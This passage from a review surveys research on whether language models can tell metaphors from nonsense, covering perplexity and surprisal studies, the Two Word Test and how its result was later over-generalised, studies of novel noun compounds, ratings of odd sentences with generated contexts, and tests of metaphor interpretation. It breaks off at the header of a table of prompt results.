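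The way the sentences were written probably accounts for much of this. The literal sentences in the Jankowiak set are true but unusual things to say, and participants in Jankowiak and Cieślicka's study found literal sentences of this kind only moderately familiar. A metaphor can therefore be about as probable as a literal sentence without being very familiar. In the Green set, the literal comparison stays on one subject, and a model can easily predict "solution" and "problem" after "answer" and "riddle". The metaphor and the anomaly both change the subject, and in both the words of the second pair are associated: "key" with "lock", and "jersey" with "number". Only the relation is wrong in the anomaly, so a model has to detect a mismatch between relations and can't rely on association.

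Larger models were better at telling metaphors from anomalies. In Meta's OPT family, the typical anomaly in the Jankowiak set was 1.14 times as perplexing as the metaphor for the model with 125 million parameters, and 2.15 times as perplexing for the model with 66 billion. In the Green set, the ratio rose from 0.91 to 1.11 over the same range. Every Llama and Mistral model showed a reliable difference between Green's metaphors and anomalies, but most of the older models did not. The gap between metaphors and literal sentences in the Green set changed much less with model size.

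Even so, perplexity often misordered the sentences within individual triples. Ranking the three Jankowiak sentences by Llama 3's perplexity gave the order literal, metaphor, anomaly, from most to least probable, in only 37.5% of triples, compared with 17% for a random order. Most errors were in the order of the literal sentence and the metaphor. The metaphor was the most probable sentence in 38% of triples and the anomaly in 10%.

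In the Cardillo pairs, sentences that people rated as more figurative tended to be less probable, but the highest correlation for any model was 0.41. Boisson and colleagues point to "The exhibition was a smash", which is very figurative but very common. Perplexity reflects how familiar an expression is, but people can recognize that a familiar expression is figurative.

### Asking the same models directly

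Boisson and colleagues also gave the sentences to models that follow instructions. Each prompt contained all the sentences in a set, and for a triple it stated that exactly one was literal, one metaphorical and one anomalous. The model had to say which was which. The table gives the percentage of sentences labelled correctly:

| Model | Cardillo | Jankowiak | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 78.6 |
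| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 88.7 | 89.0 | 64.3 |
| Mixtral Instruct 8x22B | 82.0 | 81.9 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 chat 70B | 85.6 | 73.6 | 56.4 |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 70.5 | 59.8 | 41.2 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Models often favoured certain orders of labels, so the researchers tested every set in every possible order. On the Green triples, GPT-3.5 turbo answered "metaphor, literal, anomaly" 73% of the time, although that answer was correct for only one of the six orders.

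For most models, the most common mistake on the Jankowiak sentences was confusing metaphors with anomalies. GPT-3.5 turbo did so in 450 of its 2,160 labels, and GPT-4 did so 89 times. GPT-4 scored lower on the Green set, where 92 of its 154 mistakes confused literal with metaphorical comparisons and 48 confused metaphors with anomalies. The first kind of mistake is understandable, because the literal answer-and-solution comparison and the metaphorical answer-and-key comparison are both valid analogies and differ mainly in how far apart their subjects are.

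Llama 3 labelled 89% of the Jankowiak sentences correctly, although its perplexities rarely put the sentences in the right order. Labelling was scored by sentence and ordering by triple, but the gap is too wide for that to be the only reason. Perplexity combines every way a sentence can be unexpected into one number. The prompt specifies which distinction to make, so the model can apply what it has learned about the words "metaphor" and "anomalous". It can also compare the sentences with one another.

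The prompt also makes the task easier because a model that recognises the literal sentence and the anomaly can identify the metaphor by elimination. The high scores therefore show that models could rank three sentences against each other, but not that they could judge whether one sentence makes sense on its own, as a reader does on meeting "failures are bruises" in a book. Memorisation may also have raised the scores, since the sentences come from published experiments.

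### Metaphors in the SAT analogy test

In their last experiment, Boisson and colleagues tested whether metaphor makes a four-term analogy harder. They took the 374 SAT questions that Turney had used and sorted the correct answers into metaphorical and non-metaphorical analogies. For example, they counted "weave is to fabric what write is to text" as metaphorical because people can speak of weaving a text.

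The annotators found it hard to agree on which analogies were metaphorical. After the first round, the average correlation between their scores was only 0.17. They often could not think of a context in which an analogy would work as a metaphor until somebody supplied one. "Playwright is to actor what composer is to musician" looked more metaphorical after one of them wrote, "The playwright made him the gong in the symphony of his play." Sharing such sentences raised the correlation to 0.48. They labelled 103 analogies metaphorical and 239 non-metaphorical, and left out 32.

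The researchers first took whichever of the five completions had the lowest perplexity as the model's answer, and then asked the models to choose. Guessing would score 20%:

| Model | Perplexity: non-metaphorical | Perplexity: metaphorical | Prompt: non-metaphorical | Prompt: metaphorical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XXL | 55.6% | 42.7% | 41.6% | 44.5% |
| Llama 2 chat 70B | 59.4% | 56.3% | 41.0% | 49.5% |
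| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 46.9% | 43.7% | 55.8% | 62.5% |
| Mixtral Instruct 8x7B | 50.6% | 50.5% | 45.4% | 47.6% |
| Mixtral Instruct 8x22B | 49.0% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 72.6% | 75.0% |

Small models tended to do worse on the metaphorical questions when judged by perplexity. Flan-T5 Large, for instance, scored 23% on them and 41% on the others. The gap mostly closed in the larger models, and with prompts every model did at least slightly better on the metaphorical questions. These results don't support the idea that metaphorical comparisons are harder for large models. They are weaker evidence about phrases like "heart of gold", because the SAT questions supply all four terms.

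Prompting helped Llama 3 and the larger Mixtral model, but the other three models with both kinds of score did worse on non-metaphorical questions when prompted. Boisson and colleagues suspect that perplexity underrates some of the newer instruction-tuned models, which are designed for input in a particular format. To do well when prompted, a model must follow instructions and avoid favouring an answer because of its position, so a low score on either test can reflect a problem with the method.

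### Improbable sense and probable nonsense

Those experiments used sentences that psychologists or linguists had written, whereas Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*, searched for sentences on which probabilities go wrong. Their study tests the assumption that a more probable sentence is a more sensible one, though it was not about metaphor. They compared nine models, from simple counts of two-word sequences to GPT-2, by finding pairs of sentences that two models ranked in opposite orders. A hundred English speakers then chose which sentence in a pair they would be more likely to come across.

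On random sentence pairs from Reddit, the models mostly agreed with one another and predicted people's choices about equally well. They made large errors on the specially chosen pairs. GPT-2 gave "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" a much higher probability than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand", but all ten people who saw the pair chose the sentence about rust.

The researchers also made new sentences by replacing words one at a time to lower the probability under one model without lowering it under another. This produced "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope", which GPT-2 rated far more probable than "You can reach his stories on an instant", and again all ten people disagreed. When Golan and colleagues paired natural sentences with altered versions that a model rated at least as probable, people systematically chose the natural ones for all nine models, although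 GPT-2 matched human choices best overall.

A search designed to find failures doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary text, and these models are all small by current standards. But a model can assign sensible average probabilities to literal sentences, metaphors and nonsense and still give a high probability to a string that nobody could interpret. A test set written by hand is unlikely to contain such strings, since a person inventing nonsense doesn't know a given model's weak points.

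Probabilities can also test interpretation. In *Language Models and the Magic of Metaphor*, Mazzoli, Suozzi and Lebani (2025) took 140 metaphors from debates in the Italian parliament and collected 2,117 different interpretations from Italian speakers. They compared each interpretation with two wrong ones, called distractors. The literal distractor for "bureaucratic elephant" was that the thing has a long trunk. Other distractors reversed the usual meaning. For "safe", which usually meant something full of excellent things, the distractor was that it contained things of little value. A model passed an item if, after the metaphor, it gave the human interpretation at least as high a probability as each distractor.

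Six Italian models passed between 39% and 47% of items, compared with 33% expected from guessing. In the Minerva family, larger models were better at rejecting reversed meanings. But only the smallest Minerva model reliably favoured human interpretations over literal ones, and the LLaMAntino model favoured the literal ones. Most models did somewhat better on metaphors that people said they heard often, such as a "demographic explosion", than on unfamiliar ones, such as a government becoming a mosquito coil for business.

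These are weak results, though the test favors literal readings. "Dry numbers are numbers that are devoid of moisture" misses the point of the metaphor, but it sounds like a dictionary entry for "dry". Mazzoli and colleagues think that such literal definitions in the training data may have raised the probability of some distractors. A model could associate dry numbers with boredom and still give the definition a higher probability. The largest of the six models had 7.4 billion parameters, so the study is also weak evidence of how the strongest models would do.

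### Novelty and word frequency

If low probability partly reflects novelty, surprisal should be higher for new metaphors than for old ones. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (Momen, Sitter and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models from the GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, the largest with 14 billion parameters. Two of its datasets label 15,155 metaphorical words in a corpus of fiction, news, academic writing and conversation, one using people's ratings of novelty and the other using whether a dictionary lists the word's sense. The other two datasets are synthetic, made up of sentences written for research. One contains the conventional and novel metaphors that Lai and colleagues wrote for their brain-recording study, and the other contains 200 sentences by GPT-4o.

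The table shows how often a randomly chosen novel metaphor had a higher surprisal than a randomly chosen conventional one. Chance is 50%. Each cell goes from the smallest model in a family to the largest:

| Dataset | GPT-2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus, human ratings | 82% → 78% | 77% → 74% | 80% → 74% |
| Corpus, dictionary | 79% → 77% | 74% → 72% | 77% → 72% |
| Lai's sentences | 64% → 71% | 73% → 74% | 69% → 75% |
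| GPT-4o's sentences | 76% → 79% | 75% → 78% | 69% → 77% |

Surprisal was moderately informative about metaphor novelty in all the datasets, but larger models did worse on the corpus and better on the synthetic sentences. Momen and colleagues attribute the difference to word frequency. In a corpus, words used in novel metaphors tend to be rare. Small models assign high surprisal to rare words, which helps identify novel metaphors. Large models predict rare words better, so they lose that advantage. In the synthetic sets, the same word appears in both conventional and novel metaphors, so word frequency can't separate them, and larger models do better because they use context better.

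The same researchers found that surprisal often tracked novelty better if the model had first seen the rest of the sentence. They gave the model the sentence with a blank in place of the word, followed by the complete sentence, and measured the word's surprisal in the second copy. This raised the best result on Lai's sentences to 78%. Instruction tuning weakened the link between surprisal and novelty in most cases.

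Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, tested the explanation on the corpus ratings. An identity shows what they were trying to separate:

−log P(word | context) = −log P(word) − log [P(word | context) / P(word)]

The first term on the right measures how rare the word is in general. The second depends on how much the context raises or lowers the word's probability, so only the second can reflect whether the word fits.

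They used Pythia, a family of eight models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. Word frequency alone separated novel from conventional metaphors 90% of the time, better than any of the fully trained models. The smallest model came closest after only 128 training steps. Its surprisal then had a correlation of 0.95 with word frequency, so it had learned little besides how common words are. With further training, its surprisal depended less on frequency and matched the novelty ratings less closely. A strong correlation between surprisal and novelty in a small or barely trained model is therefore poor evidence that the model has detected anything about a metaphor.

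The ratings are an imperfect standard too. In "The arrested water shone and danced", from a novel by A. S. Byatt, people rated "danced" as more novel than "arrested", although dancing water is surely the more familiar image. Neither study included nonsense. Momen and colleagues left out Lai's anomalous sentences, so their results can't show whether surprising metaphors score differently from surprising nonsense.

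### What a low probability can mean

A low score can result from a rare word, a true statement that people seldom make, a new metaphor or nonsense. Careful design rules out some of these causes. The Jankowiak triples are matched for word frequency, so rarity can't explain much of the difference within them. Comparing "His politeness was a rented tuxedo" with the sentence about a cufflink keeps word association from favouring the metaphor. Novelty is harder to rule out, because new metaphors and new nonsense are both combinations that people have rarely or never written. The N400 brain response had the same weakness in Lai and colleagues' experiment.

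Nearly all these tests also present sentences without context, where even a good metaphor may be unexpected. "A chair is a syllogism" should be more probable after the logic lesson that compared arguments to furniture. But merely repeating the words "chair" and "syllogism" beforehand would probably raise its probability too, so a rise would not prove that the model had used the comparison.

The method shows, when used on closely matched sentences, that many models treat metaphors and anomalies differently without being told to, and that the difference tends to grow with model size. That counts against the claim by Wijesiriwardene and colleagues that models cannot tell the two apart. But the method doesn't show that a model can identify an individual sentence as nonsense. It also requires access to a model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Boisson and colleagues could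 not compute perplexity for GPT-4, the most accurate model in their study, so they could test it only by prompting it.

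## Asking models whether a phrase makes sense

Researchers can ask any chatbot whether a phrase makes sense, even one whose developer does not release probabilities. Boisson and colleagues did this with GPT-4, but they gave it sentences in sets of three that it could compare. Judging a single phrase on its own is harder. The test of this that critics of language models cite most often uses two-word phrases, most of which are not metaphors.

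### The Two Word Test

Riccardi and Desai (2023), in *The Two Word Test*, asked language models to judge whether pairs of nouns such as "beach ball" and "ball beach" make sense. They chose nouns so that models could not find the answer from grammar alone. "Ball red" is wrong because English puts the adjective first, but "ball beach" breaks no such rule. The second noun in an English compound usually names the kind of thing and the first narrows it down, so a ball beach would be some sort of beach.

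The phrases and human ratings came from an earlier study, *Noun–noun combination* (Graves, Binder and Seidenberg, 2012). The researchers paired 500 common nouns in every possible way and checked the pairs against a large collection of text. They left out taboo phrases and pairs that make sense in both orders, and made the low-meaning phrases by reversing meaningful ones. Then 150 people each rated some of the resulting 2,160 phrases from 0 to 4 for how meaningful they were "as a single concept". The instructions gave "goat sky" as an example of 0, "fox mask" of 2 and "computer programmer" of 4. The middle example is odd, since a fox mask is a familiar object.

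Riccardi and Desai removed 392 phrases with average ratings between 1.5 and 2.5, leaving 1,768. Their preprint lists these as 977 nonsense phrases and 761 meaningful ones, but those numbers add up to 1,738, so at least one of the figures is probably a misprint. A misprint should not affect the main results, which depend on the share of each class that a model accepted.

In April 2023 they gave the phrases to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 turbo and Bard, then Google's chatbot. The models rarely gave ratings of 1 or 3 under the original instructions, so the researchers added an example of each, "knife army" and "soap bubble". People's average ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, whereas the models rated most phrases 2 or 3.

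To score the models, Riccardi and Desai simulated 10,000 human answers to each phrase, using the average and spread of the real ones. A model failed on a phrase if its rating had less than a 5% chance of coming from that distribution:

| Model | Failures, all phrases | Failures, the 868 phrases people agreed on most |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23% | 23% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49% | 62% |
| Bard | 43% | 58% |

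Bard and GPT-3.5 failed more often on the phrases that people found easiest. This is probably because human ratings of those phrases hardly varied, so a cautious rating of 2 counted as a failure. Both models' ratings were closer to random ratings than to those of the simulated people.

### The yes-or-no version

The models might have understood the phrases but handled the scale badly, so Riccardi and Desai also asked for a plain "makes sense" or "nonsense". They scored these answers with d-prime, which discounts a judge's general leaning towards one answer. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the meaningful phrases (hits) and 17% of the nonsense (false alarms):

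d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.17) = 0.84 − (−0.95) ≈ 1.8

A more lenient judge who accepts 95% of the meaningful phrases and 44% of the nonsense also has a d-prime of about 1.8. The two are equally good at telling the classes apart, but the second says yes more readily. A separate measure, β, describes that leaning:

ln β = [z(false alarms)² − z(hits)²] / 2

A negative value means that the judge leans towards "makes sense". The preprint gives d-prime and β for each model, and together they determine how many phrases of each class the model accepted. The percentages in this table come from that calculation:

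| Model | Phrases | d-prime | Meaningful phrases accepted | Nonsense accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | All | 0.55 | 77% | 57% |
| Bard | Most agreed on | 0.74 | 78% | 51% |
| GPT-3.5 | All | 0.78 | 93% | 75% |
| GPT-3.5 | Most agreed on | 1.23 | 95% | 65% |
| GPT-4 | All | 1.79 | 75% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | Most agreed on | 2.58 | 87% | 7% |

These percentages reconcile two conflicting statements in Riccardi and Desai's preprint, that Bard consistently accepted highly nonsensical phrases and that it was conservative and tended to reject sensible ones. Bard accepted more than half of the nonsense phrases, so it leaned slightly towards "makes sense". It was conservative only compared with GPT-3.5, which accepted three quarters of them.

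Across the whole set, GPT-4 was no better than the other two at recognising meaningful phrases. Its advantage came almost entirely from rejecting nonsense, an ability that critics say language models lack. Riccardi and Desai nevertheless concluded that it was significantly worse than people. Their significance test compares how many phrases GPT-4 called sensible with how many the human ratings counted as sensible, so a judge who guessed in the right proportions would pass it. The preprint reports no d-prime for people. In the study of preschoolers, the adults who judged statements such as "clouds are sponges" had a d-prime of roughly 2.3 to 3.0, which is close to GPT-4's result on the agreed phrases, although the materials were very different.

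Riccardi, Desai and Xuan Yang published a longer version in the journal *Scientific Reports* in 2024. The University of South Carolina's *A penny for your bots* (2024) reports that it covered GPT-4 turbo, GPT-3.5 turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and that all four did poorly at rating the phrases. In an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, Desai adds that including more examples in the instructions helped slightly and that the yes-or-no question helped more. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did best on that question but still scored well below people. These models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

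Desai told the University of South Carolina that the models fail because they see few examples of nonsense and so try to make sense of everything. But according to the preprint, nearly everything people read is sensible too, and people can still reject nonsense. Riccardi's explanation, that related words mislead the models, is more convincing. For example, a chatbot may accept "meat kangaroo" because kangaroos have meat. This explanation also suggests a weakness in the study's design, because reversing "beach ball" produces nonsense whose two words are bound to be related.

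### How the result became a claim about metaphor

The Two Word Test is the origin of the claim that language models cannot tell meaningful assertions from nonsense. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues support that claim with a single citation, to Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The survey summarises other people's tests, and its statement about nonsense comes from Riccardi and Desai's preprint. The claim changed on the way:

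| Publication | Which models | What they judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riccardi and Desai | GPT-3.5 and Bard | Pairs of nouns | Poor at separating sense from nonsense |
| | GPT-4 | Pairs of nouns | Much better, but below people |
| Chang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and Bard | Phrases | Cannot distinguish meaningful from nonsense |
| | GPT-4 | Phrases | Significantly better, but below people |
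| Wijesiriwardene and colleagues | Language models in general | Assertions | Cannot distinguish meaningful from nonsense |

Chang and colleagues kept the result for GPT-4, which contradicts the general claim. Wijesiriwardene and colleagues left it out and replaced "phrases" with "assertions". An assertion is a claim that something is the case, and "ball beach" is not a claim about balls or beaches.

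The claim about metaphor therefore rests on phrases that are mostly not metaphors. "Mountain stream" means a stream in the mountains, and "dog sled" means a sled pulled by dogs. Rejecting "stream mountain" requires knowing how English orders such nouns and what kinds of mountain there are, but not describing one domain in terms of another or deciding which properties of gold apply to a person's character.

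The test still has some relevance to metaphor, because a model that accepts three quarters of all reversed noun pairs is likely to accept senseless sentences too. GPT-3.5's acceptance of a metaphor would therefore be poor evidence that it had understood it. Boisson and colleagues later found a similar difference between models: GPT-3.5 confused metaphors and anomalies far more often than GPT-4 did. On this evidence, the claim was roughly right about two models from early 2023 but already wrong about a third.

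Other researchers still cite the result without its qualification. *Does Language Model Understand Language?* (2025), which evaluates models in English and Bengali, cites the Two Word Test as evidence that people excel at combining words into one concept while language models often fall short.

### Whether "cake apple" is nonsense

Many phrases the test treats as nonsense are easy to interpret. A cake apple could be an apple that holds its shape in a cake, just as a cooking apple is one for cooking. Desai himself suggests in the Sun Journal that people could call a beach covered with balls a ball beach. If a model accepts such phrases because it has found a meaning for them, it seems harsh to count this as a failure of understanding.

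Research on new noun compounds supports the objection. *From chocolate bunny to chocolate crocodile* (Coil and Shwartz, 2023) reviews experiments in which people readily interpret compounds they have never seen before. For example, most people take a "cactus fish" to be a spiky fish rather than a green one, because spikes are more characteristic of cacti than their colour. Acceptability is also a matter of degree. *Understanding Karma Police* (Günther and Marelli, 2016) contrasts the plausible "school bus" with the less plausible "saddle olive", and reports that measures of word meaning based on how words are used in text partly predict how plausible people find a compound.

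In an experiment that Coil and Shwartz review, Louise Connell and Dermot Lynott compared two tasks on 27 new compounds. People quickly judged whether a compound made sense, apparently using shortcuts such as whether its two words belonged to the same topic. They took longer to come up with a meaning, which seemed to require imagining the thing. If people also judge sense by how closely words are related, the error in Riccardi's kangaroo example is not limited to models, and people's low ratings of "cake apple" may be first impressions that they would revise if asked what it meant.

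Coil and Shwartz tested interpretation by giving GPT-3 ten examples and asking it to paraphrase compounds. On 110 existing compounds, such as "access road", people judged 95.6% of its paraphrases acceptable. Coil and Shwartz then collected 105 compounds that were rare or missing on the web but easy enough for them to interpret themselves. For these, judges accepted 83.8% of GPT-3's paraphrases and 73.3% of those written by people recruited online. The recruits earned a fixed fee for each item, so they had little reason to think hard, and the judges marked some reasonable human answers wrong. Even so, GPT-3, which belongs to the same family as GPT-3.5, could often find a meaning for a new compound.

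Some of GPT-3's answers look copied from its training text. It once described a "chocolate crocodile" as a large, aggressive reptile native to Africa, leaving out the chocolate. Coil and Shwartz compared its paraphrases with a large collection of web text to see how much it had copied. For familiar compounds, correct paraphrases shared more word sequences with the web text than incorrect ones did. Incorrect paraphrases shared more when the compounds were new, so copying was more likely to produce a wrong paraphrase.

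Rambelli, Chersoni and colleagues (2024) found less favourable results in *Can Large Language Models Interpret Noun-Noun Compounds?* They tested whether models could apply the interpretation of an established compound to a similar new one, for example from "carrot cake", a cake made of carrots, to "carrot dessert". The models recognised some relations better than others and had serious difficulty with the new compounds. In this task, models had to identify the particular relation between the two nouns, whereas Coil and Shwartz accepted any paraphrase that judges found reasonable.

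Neither study included compounds that a model ought to reject. Coil and Shwartz kept only compounds they could interpret, so a system that finds a meaning in everything would do well on their test and badly on the Two Word Test. GPT-3.5 may have accepted so many phrases because it found meanings for them, or it may have said yes without finding any. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by asking the model to paraphrase each phrase it accepts and having people judge whether the paraphrase is reasonable.

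Desai answers the objection by saying that phrases like "ball beach" have no commonly understood meaning. He concedes that the test has no objectively right answers, but he thinks it measures whether models share people's sense of what is meaningful. He describes the models as too creative. This matters in practice, he argues, because an automated assistant that receives an e-mail meant for somebody else should say that the message makes no sense, rather than invent an interpretation and act on it.

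This is a reasonable defence of the test, since the models had the same instructions as the people and answered differently. People rated "cake apple" about 1 out of 4 on average, and Desai reports that all the models in the later study rated it between 2 and 4. But the defence makes the test even less relevant to metaphor, because a judge could pass the Two Word Test by accepting only phrases with a commonly understood meaning. That judge would reject every new metaphor, such as "His politeness was a rented tuxedo", which has no commonly understood meaning because nobody uses it.

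### Checking the human standard

Any such comparison also depends on how well people actually do. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (Rakshit, Hu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined another test on which models had seemed to understand language worse than people. The test used short puzzles about who did what to whom. In one, Cleo kissed Alice, Mary kissed both of them, and the question is whether Mary was kissed. The expected answer is no, although someone who kisses two friends is often kissed back.

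The original study put human accuracy at about 90%. Rakshit and colleagues gave the puzzles to 120 people, who scored 85% when they could look back at the statements and 73% when they could not. GPT-4 did better than the second group, and GPT-5 did better than both. The original researchers had also marked many of the models' free-text answers as wrong. New judges reviewed 840 of these answers, and in 191 cases at least 80% of the judges disagreed with a mark of "wrong".

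The Two Word Test's scoring is less open to this kind of mistake, because its answers come from 150 people rather than from the researchers. But those people rated phrases on a scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings and discarded phrases with middling averages. An individual would sometimes disagree with the average, for instance someone who had just seen a beach full of balls. Measuring how often that happens requires asking people the same yes-or-no questions as the models.

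### Rating odd sentences with and without a context

Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, tested how much supposed nonsense really is nonsense and how much is merely anomalous. They took 40 sentences from each of five collections that other researchers had built from strange or impossible sentences:

| Collection | What makes its sentences odd | Example |
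|---|---|---|
| ADEPT | An adjective that makes the statement impossible | "Dead ice is melted." |
| BLiMP | Lifeless things doing what only living things do | "Every pie knows Eva." |
| PAP | Implausible subjects and objects | "The humor requires the merger." |
| CConS | Impossible sizes | "A plane entered a car." |
| Cusp | Metaphors that researchers altered into nonsense | "The date was a bus." |

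The last collection is the one that Griciūtė and colleagues made.

For each sentence, two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, each wrote a context in which it would make sense. Sixteen people recruited online then rated the sentences from 1 ("nonsensical") to 7 ("makes sense"), first alone and then with one of the contexts. Each sentence received four pairs of ratings, two for each model's context.

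People did not treat the sentences as nonsense even without a context. Their scores averaged about 3.9 and were spread almost evenly over the scale. Both raters gave the top score of 7 to 36% of the ADEPT examples, including "You use a false needle to draw a thread". Average ratings rose to 5.3 with Phi's contexts and 5.4 with Llama's. The rating for "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" rose from 1 to 6 with either context. In Llama's explanation, flashes of lightning made the figures in a portrait appear to run.

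Both models failed on some sentences, such as "The posterity conducts the origin". Olsen and Padó report that people rated 45.5% of the sentences as purely nonsensical when they stood alone and 24.5% in context. These figures probably count every sentence that received at least one score of 1, because only 56 of the roughly 800 ratings in context were that low. If so, the share of sentences that people agreed were nonsense was smaller.

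This is partly because the collections mix different kinds of oddity. A real plane can't enter a car, but readers can understand the sentence and imagine a toy plane doing it. A story about a magical bakery could make "every pie knows Eva" literally true. These sentences already have a meaning, and the context only supplies a situation where they are true. For "The date was a bus", however, the context has to supply a figurative meaning. The models explained sentences from Cusp as figurative 26 times, and those from each of the other collections 4 to 9 times. Context raised the ratings of Cusp sentences by an average of 1.7 points, the smallest rise among the five collections.

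If people can find meaning in many of Griciūtė's sentences, discussed earlier, a model that accepts one has not necessarily made a mistake. Such readings may also help explain why people disagreed with about one label in eight.

The ratings should be treated with some caution, because the raters hardly agreed with one another. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.164, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. Ties aside, this means two raters put a pair of sentences in the same order only about 58% of the time. Averages over 200 sentences can still be informative, but any single sentence's score is unreliable. The raters also saw the context immediately after giving their first score, so they may have guessed that it was supposed to help. Giving some raters an irrelevant context would have shown how much of the rise was due to that guess.

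Most of the contexts were specific to their sentences. Olsen and Padó classified 171 of them as describing a particular setting, such as a planning meeting for a corporate event, and 78 as fantasy, where almost any sentence can make sense. In 24 cases the model described the sentence as jargon. For example, it described "Small bush wins no more" as a saying among poker players. The researchers found no trace of many of these phrases online.

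The two models also rated the sentences without context, and they were much stricter than people. Llama's most common score was 1, and Phi's was 2. GPT-3.5, by contrast, called most reversed noun pairs meaningful, so language models do not all tend to find sense in everything. Olsen and Padó suggest that people were more generous because they kept switching between bare sentences and contexts, which may have encouraged them to imagine a context every time. The models judged each sentence without that encouragement.

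Strict ratings don't necessarily show that a model can tell sense from nonsense. All 200 sentences came from collections of odd sentences, with no ordinary sentences or good metaphors for comparison, so the hit and false-alarm rates needed for d-prime can't be calculated. A model that rated every sentence 1 would look very strict. The effect of context is more informative. Both models gave higher scores when a sentence came with a context, and Llama's pattern closely matched that of people, so its low scores for sentences without context did not come from an inability to work out what they could mean.

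### Which ratings of metaphors models reproduce

In most of the tests so far, the oddity of the phrases was the point. Pissani, Jobanputra and Demberg (2026), in *LLMs replicate metaphor norms based on word co-occurrence*, gave models real metaphors and asked more detailed questions. Their material was 300 two-word expressions such as "sharp mind", "couch potato" and "unkempt afternoon", which 164 native English speakers had already rated. Eight models with between 15 and 685 billion parameters rated the same expressions, three times each. The table gives the range of correlations between the models' average ratings and people's:

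| Property | What the rater judges | Lowest and highest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | How often one has met the expression | 0.58 to 0.77 |
| Metaphoricity | How far it reads as metaphorical and not literal | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Concreteness | Whether the senses can perceive what the source conveys | 0.44 to 0.60 |
| Aptness | How well the source captures features of the target | 0.24 to 0.46 |
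| Constituency | Which of the two words carries the metaphor | 0.05 to 0.81 |

The figures for familiarity and aptness are for expressions given to the models in a sentence. Without the sentence, the correlations were somewhat lower for familiarity and about the same for aptness.

Pissani and colleagues conclude that models do well on properties that depend on how often words occur together and badly on those that require relating the source to the target. Familiarity and aptness fit this conclusion, because a model can estimate how familiar "cold feet" is from its training text but has to connect sharpness with intelligence to judge whether "sharp" suits a mind. People's ratings of familiarity and aptness had a correlation of 0.75, so some of the models' modest success with aptness may come from estimating how common the expressions are.

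Constituency does not fit. Rating it requires judging how the two words relate, for example seeing that an "early bird" is a person who really is early but isn't a bird. Five of the eight models reached correlations between 0.69 and 0.81, and four of those five did better on constituency than on familiarity. The other three, Llama 3.3, Mistral Small and Apertus, scored 0.45 or less. All three are ordinary instruction-tuned models, while the successful group includes the variants that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This is only a pattern among eight models, but it suggests that some models, rather than language models in general, have trouble identifying the figurative word.

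Even the reasoning models scored poorly on aptness. People agree less about aptness than about familiarity, which limits how closely any model can match their average rating, but the difference is not nearly enough to explain the gap in the models' results. The reliability of the average human rating was 0.78 for aptness and 0.88 for familiarity.

The weakness also showed when Pissani and colleagues used model ratings in place of human ones to predict behaviour. In an earlier experiment with 24 of the metaphors, readers were more accurate at continuing a sentence after an apt metaphor. The aptness ratings of only one of the eight models reproduced this effect. No model's aptness ratings for the 24 metaphors correlated significantly with people's, and some models rated them all almost the same. Correlations are hard to detect in such a small set, but several models' familiarity and metaphoricity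 ratings still correlated significantly with people's.

Aptness is the property closest to the distinction between metaphor and nonsense, because the source in a senseless pairing captures nothing important about the target. But all 300 expressions were metaphors, and judging how apt a metaphor is may be harder than recognizing that a phrase isn't a metaphor. A model that misjudges whether "unkempt afternoon" is more apt than "nodding leaves" might still easily reject "unkempt longitude" as nonsense.

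## Tests of whether models interpret metaphors correctly

A model can rate "her mind is a steel trap" as meaningful without being able to explain it. Interpretation tests check whether the model can explain the metaphor, which is better evidence of understanding than a rating. But most of these tests contain only metaphors, so a high score doesn't show how the model would handle nonsense.

### Three formats

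| Format | Example | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a paraphrase | "The clothing has the smell of a crowded gym." Does it smell pleasant or awful? | Pick the word that goes with "gym" |
| Judge whether a sentence follows | "Came the Spring with all its blunder." Does "Came the Spring with all its splendor" follow? | Compare the two words that differ |
| Explain freely | What does "a cemetery is a sad theatre" mean? | State something true of all cemeteries |

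A multiple-choice test shows only that a model prefers the right reading to the wrong ones offered. Judging whether a second sentence follows from a metaphorical one is closer to what readers do, since it requires drawing a conclusion. But researchers often make the second sentence by changing one word of the first, so comparing the two reveals which word to interpret.

A model is least likely to pass by luck when it has to explain a metaphor in its own words, because it must find the interpretation itself. However, people usually have to judge the explanations, and they may reward good prose. An explanation can also be true without showing that the model understood the metaphor. If a metaphor compares a cemetery to a theatre, "People mourn the dead there" is true of the cemetery but doesn't depend on the comparison.

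### Prompts based on psychological theories

One way to detect shortcuts is to remove the metaphor and see whether the model still picks the right paraphrase. *Psychologically-informed chain-of-thought prompts for metaphor understanding in large language models* (Prystawski, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2022) includes this check in a test of two versions of GPT-3, the large DaVinci and the smaller Curie. The researchers wrote four paraphrases for each metaphor and scored them from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). For "a bagpipe is a newborn baby", "loud" scored 4, "delicate" 3, "a musical instrument" 2 and "quiet" 1.

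Each prompt contained ten solved examples, and some of these reasoned in the way that a psychological theory says people do. One version first identified the question the speaker was answering, such as how a bagpipe sounds. Another looked for a property that the two things share, as comparison theories propose. The table shows average scores on 150 metaphors, where guessing would give 2.5:

| Prompt | Curie | DaVinci |
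|---|---|---|
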